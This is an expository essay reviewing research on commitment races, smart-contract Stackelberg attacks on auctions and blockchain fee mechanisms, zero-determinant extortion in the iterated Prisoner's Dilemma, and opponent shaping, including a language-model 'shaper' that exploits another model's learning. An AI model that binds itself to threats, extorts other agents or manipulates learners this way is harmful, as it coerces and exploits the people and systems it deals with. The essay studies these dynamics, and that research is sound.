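If the earliest rule wins, each side has a reason to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this a commitment race. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation. When two such agents interact, the first to commit can therefore largely control the other.

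In Kokotajlo's sense of "first", an agent becomes the follower when it learns of the other's commitment and lets that shape its own choices, even if the other commits later in time. An agent that works out today what a rival will bind itself to next year, and adapts, has already become the follower. Learning about the other side can thus put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much about whom it will meet.

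Two agents may each commit without knowing that the other has. In Chicken, if both commit to going straight, they crash. If each driver would swerve without a commitment, choosing whether to commit has the same payoffs as choosing whether to go straight. So being able to commit leaves them with the same problem one step earlier, when they know less.

Commitments that look reasonable can conflict too. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different theories of fair division. Suppose they have to divide $100, and B can use at most $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could get, here two thirds, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A has committed to the second rule and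 B to the first, their demands add up to $116.67, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two systems meet many years after committing and end up in all-out war.

He describes the race as a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all the agents learned more before binding themselves, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. He argues that the stakes justify more thought than the problem has had, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

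### Replies to Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents can make dangerous commitments, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they are wise enough to choose better ones. To the objection that ruinous fights over threats are rare among people, he replies that a person can't simply decide to become vengeful for life, whereas a program can do it by changing its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people and care less about their reputation.

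In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky argued that only foolish agents would get into such races. Suppose one player demands $6 of a $10 prize, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Yudkowsky would consider $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The player making the demand would then get slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so committing to it early would gain them nothing.

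Kokotajlo agreed that agents this sophisticated would probably cope, but his argument is about agents that look only at consequences. Once the demand for $6 is binding, such an agent will accept it, because accepting brings $4 and following Yudkowsky's rule brings only about $3.33 on average. Kokotajlo worried that developers might build agents of this kind, because standard accounts of rationality recommend best responses.

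Yudkowsky's rule also needs a standard of fairness. Another commenter pointed out that an opponent can commit to punishing anyone whose standard differs from its own. Each side's rule is then designed to make the other adapt, and the rules don't determine which side should. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, and was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in principle.

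Other commenters suggested commitments with exceptions. An agent could commit to following a rule unless it learns that its beliefs were wrong, or unless it meets an agent that has made some particular commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to choose the exceptions. While thinking about them, it may realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception for those opponents, which means giving in to them before meeting them.

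Kokotajlo later became more hopeful about the outcome. People and AI systems usually start out with habits from evolution, training or culture that protect them from bullies. The more agents that have such habits, the less anyone gains from a ruthless commitment. He still considered the problem one of his main priorities.

### Smart contracts

Kokotajlo's agents need a way to bind themselves that others can check. Smart contracts, the self-executing programs on blockchains, come close to providing one. Anyone can read such a contract, and its author can't change what it does after publishing it. In principle, one contract can act on the content of another. Landis and Schwartzbach use the term absolute commitment for an irrevocable commitment that can depend on other commitments.

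A contract can make a threat without working out how every other program will behave, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. It can require the other player to publish one exact text and treat anything else as a refusal, as Tennenholtz's copy-checker does.

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions in which all the bidders can use such contracts. A Stackelberg attack is a commitment of this kind that changes the outcome of a game in the attacker's favour. The name comes from Stackelberg games, the economists' term for games with a leader and followers.

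### An attack on an auction

Suppose three bidders compete for two identical slots, and each knows what a slot is worth to the others. A slot is worth 8 to the low bidder, 10 to the middle bidder and 12 to the high bidder. The two highest bids win, the winners pay what they bid, and ties are settled by lot. Normally the middle and high bidders each bid just over 8, and the low bidder drops out.

Now the high bidder publishes a contract. It bids two cents if both other bidders publish contracts that bid one cent, and just over 8 if either of them does anything else. If they comply, the high bidder is sure of a slot, and the other two have an even chance of getting the second one. Ignoring the cents, the expected gains are as follows:

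| | Ordinary auction | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Low bidder (8)** | 0 | 4 |
| **Middle bidder (10)** | 2 | 5 |
| **High bidder (12)** | 4 | 12 |
| **Auctioneer** | 16 | 0 |

The attack depends on the middle bidder complying. Refusing restores the ordinary auction, where the middle bidder gains 10 − 8 = 2, while complying brings half of 10, or 5. If the low bidder valued a slot at only 2, the ordinary price would be just over 2, and the middle bidder would refuse and gain almost 8. The attack works only if the lowest value is more than half the middle one, here above 5.

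A verbal agreement would not be enough, because the middle bidder could promise to bid one cent and then bid three, which would secure a slot. The contracts let the bidders collude without trusting each other, and the auctioneer loses almost all its revenue. The expected total value also falls from 22 to 21, because the low bidder gets the second slot half the time.

Among the bidders, this attack isn't extortion, because the high bidder threatens only to bid as usual and all three gain by complying. Landis and Schwartzbach's other case, in which the low bidder leads, is different. With values of 4, 8 and 12, which are in the same proportions as the expected values in their example, the low bidder threatens to bid just over 8, twice what a slot is worth to them, unless both others comply. In the ordinary auction, the high bidder pays 4 and gains 8. If the low bidder carries out the threat,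 the high bidder pays 8 and gains only 4. Complying gives an even chance of 12, or 6 on average, so the high bidder complies and is 2 worse off than if nobody had been able to commit. Carrying out the threat would cost the low bidder 4, so the bid would make no sense except as a threat.

In larger auctions, a single bidder with a very high value could spoil the attack by refusing the lottery. The leader can prevent this by guaranteeing such bidders slots. Suppose 150 bidders with values from 51 to 200 compete for 100 slots, so the ordinary price is just over 100. If the leader guarantees slots to the 20 highest bidders, including itself, the other 130 share 80 slots. The highest bidder in the lottery values a slot at 180, and expects about 111 from the lottery and 80 from refusing. All the others in the lottery also do better by complying.

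Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that if bidders' values are drawn uniformly at random from a range starting at zero, the attack almost always works in large auctions with up to 53 per cent more bidders than slots. This claim looks too strong. With 150 bidders valuing a slot at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 150, the ordinary price is just over 50. The highest bidder in the lottery values a slot at 130 and expects 80 from either complying or refusing, so small differences would decide whether the attack works, although the leader can look for a number of guaranteed slots that makes complying the better choice. The attack works more reliably when values are closer together.

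The calculation also assumes that bidders don't mind gambling. Some middle bidders would rather have a certain 2 than an even chance of 10 or nothing. On Ethereum, the blockchain that Landis and Schwartzbach mainly have in mind, users pay a base fee, which the system destroys, and a tip to whoever assembles the block. The attack lets them avoid most of the tip but not the base fee.

### Which games resist

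Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make absolute commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The definition covers every order because committing first is usually an advantage, and the game's designer often can't control who commits first.

The researchers compared two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. Only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can publish a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and the buyer loses a deposit. In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, a blog post about this work, the researchers write that they found attacks on most of the blockchain games they studied and don't fully understand what makes a game resilient.

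*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes one of these attacks. MEV is the profit that block producers can make by choosing which transactions to include and in what order. Normally, if one producer overcharges a user, the user can wait for the next. In the attack, the first producer threatens later producers to make them commit to excluding the user's transaction. If they refuse, the first producer charges the user nothing extra, and they lose the income from the transaction. If they comply, the user cannot turn to another producer, and the first can take the transaction's full value.

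There is no practical general test for resilience. The number of strategies a player could commit to grows exponentially with the size of the game, and each additional player who can commit multiplies the possibilities. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that testing for resilience is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem. Even checking whether a single commitment could change the outcome is hard in three-player games where the players can't see all of each other's moves.

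There is a fast method for games with two players who see every move. It works because a leader can force the follower to accept an outcome if the leader can also bring about something the follower likes less. In one example, the first player chooses whether to hand over a coin, and then the second player can trigger a nuclear war. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin because the threat of war is not credible. If the second player can commit in advance to starting the war unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

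If a game resists when a given number of players can commit, it also resists when fewer can. A designer who finds that a game resists when all players can commit therefore doesn't need to test it with fewer.

### Obstacles on existing blockchains

In the blog post, Landis and Schwartzbach explain why they thought nobody could yet carry out these attacks. They expected that if the attacks were possible, someone would already have made a lot of money from them and probably destroyed some blockchains. This is only indirect evidence, but they also give technical reasons. Ethereum users had to fix their tips when they published a transaction, so a tip could not depend on what other people's contracts did. It was also very hard for a contract to check whether someone had published another contract, let alone what was in it. Finally, the other players have to know about the attack before they can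 give in to it.

None of these obstacles is fundamental. The post sketches a way around the second, in which a contract waits for a set time and then checks whether a certain address has published a contract with the right fingerprint. Landis and Schwartzbach noted that developers were adding ways to attach programs to trades, and worried that the problem might be impossible to fix once such features were powerful enough. The auction attack would also cost little to try, because the high bidder's contract bids as usual if the other bidders don't notice it.

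### A compulsory delay

*Boomerang*, a forum post responding to Kokotajlo's, proposes a system to make commitment races less dangerous. The system requires a registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, that everyone uses to record commitments and when they arrive. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before that deadline, its maker sends the registry a scrambled version of a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, then reveals the decision after the deadline. A player may make that decision depend on another player's decision only if the other player's deadline comes first.

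The post illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, the one who swerves gets −20, and each gets −100 if they crash. The delay is one minute. The first driver commits to going straight one second into the game. The second driver hasn't seen this and makes the same commitment a second later. Without the delay, they would crash. With it, the second driver can submit the decision "withdraw if the first driver doesn't". The first driver knows this and keeps the commitment, so the second driver withdraws and swerves.

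The final decisions have to stay secret until the deadline. Otherwise the second driver could announce that she will never withdraw, and the first would have to back down to avoid a crash. To discourage such announcements, the rules allow anyone who learns a decision early to cancel the commitment. The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. If a further rule lets the first driver's decision depend on a later offer, the second could propose that both stop, declare the first the winner and pay a small sum. In the post's example, the first driver gets 11 this way and the second −1.

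*Boomerang* aims to leave only one race to commit, at the very beginning. Whoever registers first gets the better outcome, and the delay may even make agents hurry more. With the earlier payoffs for Chicken, the risk of a crash gives a driver some reason not to commit. If the registry instead gives 4 to the first driver and 2 to the second whenever both commit, and each is equally likely to be first, committing yields 3 on average against a driver who also commits, while not committing yields 2. Against a driver who doesn't commit, committing yields 4 and not committing yields 3. Each driver therefore does best to commit at once, but the race no longer ends in a crash.

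That holds only if everyone stays within the system. A commenter objected that a first mover would rather use a commitment that can't be withdrawn. The post's defenders answered that the first mover loses nothing by registering, because its deadline comes first and the second mover will then withdraw. This is right for a player who is sure of being first, but one who expects to be second has a reason to bind itself elsewhere before the other registers. The post suggests that participants could penalise outside commitments, but concedes that each would prefer to leave this to others. It also describes a way to cheat within the system, in which a player publicly announces a decision and gives its access key to a trusted agent, who submits that decision without revealing to anyone the secret used to scramble it.

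Readable agents could defeat the secrecy rule without any such helper. Suppose the second driver is a program whose public code never withdraws a commitment. Scrambling its decision hides nothing, because anyone can predict the decision from the code. A first driver who has read the code loses less by withdrawing (−20) than by crashing (−100). The program's designer wins the race to commit by publishing the code before the registry records anything.

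## Extorting an agent that learns

A learning agent's answers depend on its experience, so its code does not fix them in advance, as the code of a program that never withdraws a commitment does. But the code contains the rule by which experience changes the agent's behaviour, usually some version of "do more of whatever raised the score". Anyone who knows this rule can arrange the agent's experience so that it learns to concede, without needing to know its present policy or find an input on which it already gives in.

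### A fixed link between two scores

The simplest setting for extorting a learning agent is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play a very large number of rounds and each wants a high average score. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can force an unequal split on the other by following a simple fixed rule. They call such rules zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof.

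The rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their example, Row uses these:

| Previous round | Probability that Row cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Row cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Column cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With the usual payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives each player 1. If r and c are the average scores of Row and Column, these probabilities guarantee that

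r − 1 = 3(c − 1).

Whatever Column does, Row's gain over mutual defection is three times Column's.

Suppose both players cooperate in a share a of the rounds, only Row cooperates in a share b, and only Column cooperates in a share d. Row then cooperates in a share a + b of all rounds. Under her rule, this share is also (11/13)a + (1/2)b + (7/26)d, and over a long game the two must be equal. Multiplying by 26 and rearranging gives 4a + 13b = 7d. Row's gain over 1 is 2a − b + 4d, and Column's is 2a + 4b − d. Three times Column's gain minus Row's gain is 4a + 13b − 7d, which is zero by the previous equation. Column can change a, b and d by playing differently, but Row's gain will still be three times his.

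For any extortion factor χ of at least 1, Press and Dyson give the four probabilities, in the same order as in the table, as

1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0.

The number φ can be any value above zero up to 1/(4χ + 1). It affects how strongly Row reacts to the last round, but not the link between the scores. The example uses χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and makes the two scores equal.

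Column does best against Row's rule by always cooperating. Then b is zero and 4a = 7d, so both cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and Row defects in the other 4. Row averages 41/11, about 3.73, and Column averages 21/11, about 1.91. A factor of 5 would raise Row's best score to 3.94 and lower Column's to 1.59. As the factor grows, Row's best score approaches 4.33 and Column's falls towards 1, where he has no reason to cooperate, so Row has to leave him some gain.

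This is extortion only in a loose sense, because Column still does better than under mutual defection, as Row did in the lopsided program equilibrium. The term fits better if Column would otherwise have met a player who was content with 3 each.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose Column starts by always defecting, so that both players get 1 each round, and then cooperates once. He gets 0 in that round, a loss of 1. Row cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and once she starts, she continues with probability 1/2 each round. She therefore cooperates for an average of 7/13 rounds. Column has gone back to defecting, so he gains 4 each time she cooperates, or 28/13 on average. Overall, he gains 15/13 and Row gains 45/13. A learner that repeats whatever raised its score will cooperate more often, and Row will gain three times as much as the learner does from each improvement.

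Press and Dyson simulated a Column who kept making small changes to his strategy that raised his score, against a Row with an extortion factor of 5. They plotted runs for ten ways of weighting the possible changes and tried many more. Every run ended with Row at her maximum score of 3.94. They thought this probably always happens but had no proof. Column does no better with a longer memory or by changing strategy quickly, because the link between the scores holds against any sequence of moves.

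Row can also fix Column's average score at any value from 1 to 3. If she cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3, in the order of the table, Column averages exactly 2 whatever he does. By slowly switching between rules of this kind, she could reward him for any habit she likes. Press and Dyson suggest basing his score on some arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves. This is a more general danger for a learning agent than giving up too many points, since whoever controls its score can teach it behavior that has nothing to do with the game.

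In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the paper, Press recalls that he came across these strategies when his search program kept crashing. It crashed because he had assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score.

If Column thinks about Row's motives, he may refuse to cooperate. This lowers his score by 10/11 per round and hers by 30/11, so she may lower the extortion factor to win him back. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing works only if Row is watching. If she has "gone to lunch", as they put it, and left her rule running, refusing lowers Column's score without changing her rule. Row is then like the driver without a steering wheel, and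 a learner that looks only at its own score is a follower that gives in over many rounds.

Row must therefore keep its strategy fixed for longer than Column does. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) summarises earlier theoretical work as showing that extortionists succeed if they never change their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents.

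### When two extortionists meet

When two players both use the rule with factor 3, Row's gain must be three times Column's and Column's must be three times Row's, so both gains are zero and each player averages 1. Eventually both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again.

The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out in the online discussion that a successful strategy spreads, so its users increasingly meet one another. Dyson points there to a tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches but scored highly. Hilbe and colleagues note that more cooperative strategies can also easily take over a population of extortionists.

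Two players who know the mathematics can do better with a treaty Press proposes, in which each uses the score-fixing rules to hold the other's average at 3. Neither can gain by breaking it, because neither controls their own score. If one player's score drops, that player lowers the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, then restores it.

### Experiments with people

Hilbe and colleagues tested extortion on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without being told how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Mutual cooperation paid €0.30 each and mutual defection €0.10, while a lone defector got €0.50 and a lone cooperator nothing. Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they also tied the scores together but let the person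 come out ahead whenever cooperation broke down. Against all four, people would have earned most by always cooperating.

The extortionate programs beat every opponent but earned less than the generous ones:

| Program | Program's average per round | People in group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | €0.192 | 16 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | €0.208 | 14 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | 14 |
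| Strong generosity | €0.237 | 16 |

The strong extortionist would have earned about €0.37 per round if people had always cooperated. It earned half of that because people cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionists, compared with 67.7 per cent against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionist never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

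Cooperating ten percentage points less often with the strong extortionist cost a person €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fairness explains these refusals better than a lack of time to learn that cooperation paid. More than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced their decisions. Lack of time may have played a part, but people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and offered similar incentives.

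People's beliefs about their opponent also seem to matter. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments with longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. After a period of learning, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may care less about fairness towards a machine. They may also have seen that a program won't relent, which removes the practical reason to resist. If the second explanation is right, an extortionist gains when the other side can tell that its rule is fixed.

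### Learning programs that extort each other

Most learning programs are more like Press and Dyson's adapting player than like the students. A naive learner adjusts its policy after each game to raise its own score, and treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent shaping means choosing moves for their effect on what such a learner will do later.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. They rewarded a learning-aware agent for its total score over many games, during which its opponent kept learning. In the first experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous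 round, so the researchers could calculate expected scores exactly. Over 32 runs, the learning-aware agents discovered extortion much like Press and Dyson's, even when they started by always defecting.

The researchers then took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other. Both became cooperative. The result that two extortionists get nothing from each other assumes that neither changes, so it doesn't apply here. If one holds to the factor-3 rule, the other can raise its average from 1 to 1.91 by always cooperating. Each therefore has a reason to cooperate more, and as both do so, their attempts at extortion turn into cooperation.

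Whether agents learned to cooperate depended on the opponents they trained against. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents ended up cooperating, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of them had the chance to learn that cooperating now can make an opponent cooperate later. Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks, over five runs. Their agents did not know which type of opponent they faced and had to work it out from a long record of moves. Agents trained only against naive learners first got those learners to defect less, then exploited them towards the end.

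Shaping does not always leave a learner worse off. The researchers also used a game in which two players collect apples and can temporarily freeze each other. The apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. The learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning and to attack less often, and the naive learners scored higher than they did against agents trained with other methods.

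### A language model as the victim

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, repeated the experiment with two copies of Gemma 2, a small open language model with two billion parameters. Each model read a description of the game and the result of the previous round, and answered with a single letter. The naive learner updated its parameters after every game of 20 rounds, and the shaper only after five games. The shaper's prompt contained a running count of past outcomes, but the shaper had no access to the other model's parameters. After training, each pair played 100 games. They repeated the procedure five times, or ten times for two naive learners playing Chicken.

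The table gives average scores per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. In Chicken, two drivers got 2 each if both swerved and −5 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, that driver got 1 and the other got 3. In Matching Pennies, one player won a point from the other if their coins matched and lost a point to the other if they didn't.

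| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the victim did worse than it could have done against any extortionist of Press and Dyson's kind. With these payoffs, even an unlimited extortion factor would give the extortionist at most 3.67 and leave the victim with at least 1. The victim here got 0.10, although it could have secured 1 by always defecting. In Matching Pennies, it could have secured an average of zero by choosing at random.

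A best-responding opponent would never accept such scores, so the shaper must have exploited the way the victim learned. During training, the shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the victim cooperating, and finally let it decline. The victim learned only from the moves it made. Once it was almost always cooperating, it would rarely have discovered that defecting scored higher, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

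The effect persisted under most changes to the set-up. Victims that initially cooperated about a quarter, half or three quarters of the time all ended below 0.1. Presenting the payoffs as a table in the prompt weakened the effect, lowering the shaper's score to 3.50 and raising the victim's to 0.53. When one naive learner received a count of outcomes within the current game, both players still got 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper's advantage therefore did not come from that extra information alone, and the shaper needed to follow the victim across several updates.

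The shaper also taught the naive learner to cooperate when the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the learner then averaged 2.86 instead of 1.00. How well a naive learner does thus depends largely on the shaper's incentives. These results come from one small model that could only choose between two letters in very simple games, so it is unclear how well they carry over to larger models that bargain in words.

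### Extortion within a single game

An agent can still learn after its parameters stop changing. Language models, for example, adapt to what happened earlier in a conversation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of adaptation in small neural networks that played 100-round games with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues had used.

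The researchers first trained an agent only against opponents that followed fixed random rules, each consisting of five probabilities. The agent learned to work out which rule it faced and find a best response within the game. The researchers then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. With one training method, the extortionist averaged about 0.9, more than its victim but less than the 1 that mutual cooperation yields. With another, it averaged about 1.25. Freezing an agent's parameters therefore doesn't protect it if it can still learn with those parameters fixed, and anyone with a copy could practise on it as the Go researchers did on KataGo.

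The researchers also trained two extortionists against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more during the game, and the parameter updates then reinforced that cooperation. With the first training method, the agents reached cooperation over ten runs. With the second, they moved towards cooperation, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues also trained agents without separating these stages. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against fixed random rules, without knowing which they faced. Under both training methods, they ended up cooperating with each other.

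### Telling the agents whom they face

The researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a set-up to see whether the result depends on it. They told each agent at the start of the game whom it was playing. If the opponent followed a fixed rule, the agent received all of that rule's probabilities. If the opponent was another learner, the agent received a row of zeros, so it knew the type of opponent but not its policy. Agents with this information ended in mutual defection.

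Because the agents could read a fixed opponent, they no longer had to find out how it played. According to Weis and colleagues, this removed their incentive to develop a general ability to adapt during a game, which had made them open to extortion and, through mutual extortion, led them to cooperate. The row of zeros probably mattered too, because it let an agent treat games against learners as a separate problem. This put it in much the same position as an agent trained only against other learners. In a second ablation, agents trained that way also ended in mutual defection.

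This is evidence that information about an opponent can block one route to cooperation. It does not show that agents defect when they can read each other, because the agents saw only the policies of fixed, random opponents that could not read anything in return. No agent could inspect another learner's parameters, run a copy of it, or make its own cooperation depend on a proof about the other's code, as DUPOC does.

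Meulemans and colleagues come closer to that case in their analysis of LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 method. A LOLA agent reads its opponent's parameters, uses a presumed learning rule to calculate the opponent's next updates, and adjusts its own policy to do well after them. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they looked only a few updates ahead, but scored poorly when they looked many updates ahead, because each was trying to extort the other.

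Meulemans and colleagues trace the difference to how each agent predicts its opponent. A few updates ahead, the predicted opponent still resembles the actual one, an extortionist that won't easily give in. After many simulated updates, the predicted opponent no longer resembles the actual one and has become a naive learner that can be pushed into cooperating. When the researchers trained a new naive learner against a policy from agents that looked 20 updates ahead, the policy did extort it. The far-sighted agents scored better against each other when each took account of the other's current policy as well as the policy it was expected to learn.

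## When both sides can read: detecting and punishing extortionists

The LOLA agents read each other's parameters and used them to extort, but a target can also use what it reads to defend itself. If Bob can read Alice's program, he can see whether she would press her button and whom she would threaten. He can refuse to pay her, and he and others can punish her for trying. If Alice can read that they will do this, she has no reason to threaten him.

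To test this argument, let Alice and Bob each submit a program. The table shows what they gain or lose compared with the $10,000 that each starts with (Alice's result comes first):

| | Bob refuses all demands | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice demands $1,000 and presses the button if Bob refuses** | −500, −10,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |

### Two equilibria

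Suppose Alice never threatens and Bob never pays. Alice would lose $500 by switching to threats, and Bob would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay. Now suppose Alice always threatens and carries out the threat, and Bob always pays. Alice would give up $1,000 by not threatening, and Bob would lose $10,000 instead of $1,000 by refusing to pay. Both pairs are therefore program equilibria.

None of these programs looks at its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure Nash equilibrium of a game is also an equilibrium of the program game, however much the programs can see of each other. So making Alice and Bob more readable can't remove the equilibrium in which Bob pays.

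Reading might still make one equilibrium more likely than the other. But Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes two arguments about perfect simulators, one matching each equilibrium. In one, Alice foresees Bob's refusal, and in the other, Bob foresees her commitment. Each argument holds one program fixed and lets the other adapt to it, and simulation doesn't determine which program to hold fixed. Alice and Bob also prefer different equilibria, whereas both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

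Research on translucent players, whose intentions may leak, runs into the same difficulty. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) begins with two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will then sue too. Neither sues if pε is greater than r. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, this means a leak probability above 5 per cent.

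The same reasoning can support Bob's refusal. *Translucent Players* (2016) describes a player who expects the other to detect a change of strategy with probability α and respond to it. Suppose Alice makes no threat if she detects that Bob would refuse, and otherwise threatens him and presses the button when he refuses. Refusing then costs Bob 10,000(1 − α) on average, so he should refuse if α is above 90 per cent.

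But Bob could equally believe that Alice would see his refusal and press the button anyway. Halpern and Pass's most general model allows either belief. It rules out a strategy only if the strategy's best possible result is worse than another strategy's worst. Bob loses either nothing or $10,000 if he refuses, and either nothing or $1,000 if he is willing to pay, so the model rules out neither of his strategies. It doesn't rule out either of Alice's programs. Critch and colleagues caution that the assumptions about rationality behind such results may be unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions.

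### What the folk theorem allows Alice to take

So far Alice could demand only $1,000. Suppose instead that Bob can hand over any amount, and that Alice can press the button whatever he does. Pressing it costs him $10,000 even if he pays, so he can end up in debt. Both act at the same time. If the programs can't read each other, the only equilibrium is for Bob to pay nothing and Alice not to press the button, because paying only loses Bob money and pressing only loses Alice money.

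If the programs can read each other, many more outcomes become possible. Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least their minimax payoff. Alice can guarantee herself 0 by never pressing the button. She can also press it whatever Bob does, so his minimax payoff is −10,000.

A program equilibrium therefore exists in which Bob pays $9,999. Both players submit the same text, under which Bob pays this amount and Alice does not press the button. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program presses the button and he loses at least $10,000. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program pays nothing and she gets at most $0.

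Similar equilibria exist for every payment from $0 to $10,000, and some of them waste money. In one, Bob pays $4,000 and Alice's program still presses the button half the time. Bob loses $9,000 on average and Alice gains $3,750, but neither can do better by submitting a different text. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a similar danger in earlier work on players who can simulate each other. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

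This kind of extortion depends on Alice being able to read Bob. Duclaux and colleagues' result on partial reading implies that Bob pays nothing in any pure equilibrium if he can always change what his program does without Alice noticing. But in practice, most extortionists can wait to see whether the money arrives before they act. This returns Alice and Bob to the first game, in which Bob's best response is to pay once Alice has committed herself.

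### Why refusing is cheap in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can refuse every bargain, defect, and still get at least 1. DUPOC relies on this when it defects because it has found no proof of cooperation. In the lopsided equilibrium that gave Row 1.2, Row would have lost only 0.2 by refusing. Bob has no such safe action, and refusing a committed Alice costs him $9,000 more than paying her.

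This difference also matters when programs compete in a population and the more successful ones become more common. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this for eight Prisoner's Dilemma programs that could read each other, and every population ended in full cooperation.

Suppose many Alices and Bobs with the programs in the table meet at random. While nobody makes threats, Bobs who would pay do as well as those who would refuse, so the share of payers can grow by chance. Once it passes one third, threatening everyone becomes profitable. Then a Bob who refuses loses ten times as much as one who pays, and the refusers die out.

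Alices who can read Bobs' decision procedures may prevent this. If they threaten only Bobs who would pay, those Bobs lose money from the start, while refusers lose nothing. The payers then die out before their share reaches one third.

### A program that tests threats

Bob could try to write a program that gives in only when refusing would not have prevented the threat. PrudentBot is a possible model, because it also tests how its opponent would treat DefectBot. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a version of PrudentBot that accepts a proof that the opponent would probably defect.

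Let NeverPay be a program that refuses every demand. When Alice makes a threat, Bob's program does the following:

1. It looks for a proof that Alice's program would also threaten NeverPay and press the button after the refusal.
2. If it finds one, it pays, as long as the demand is smaller than the harm and paying prevents the harm.
3. If it finds none, it refuses.

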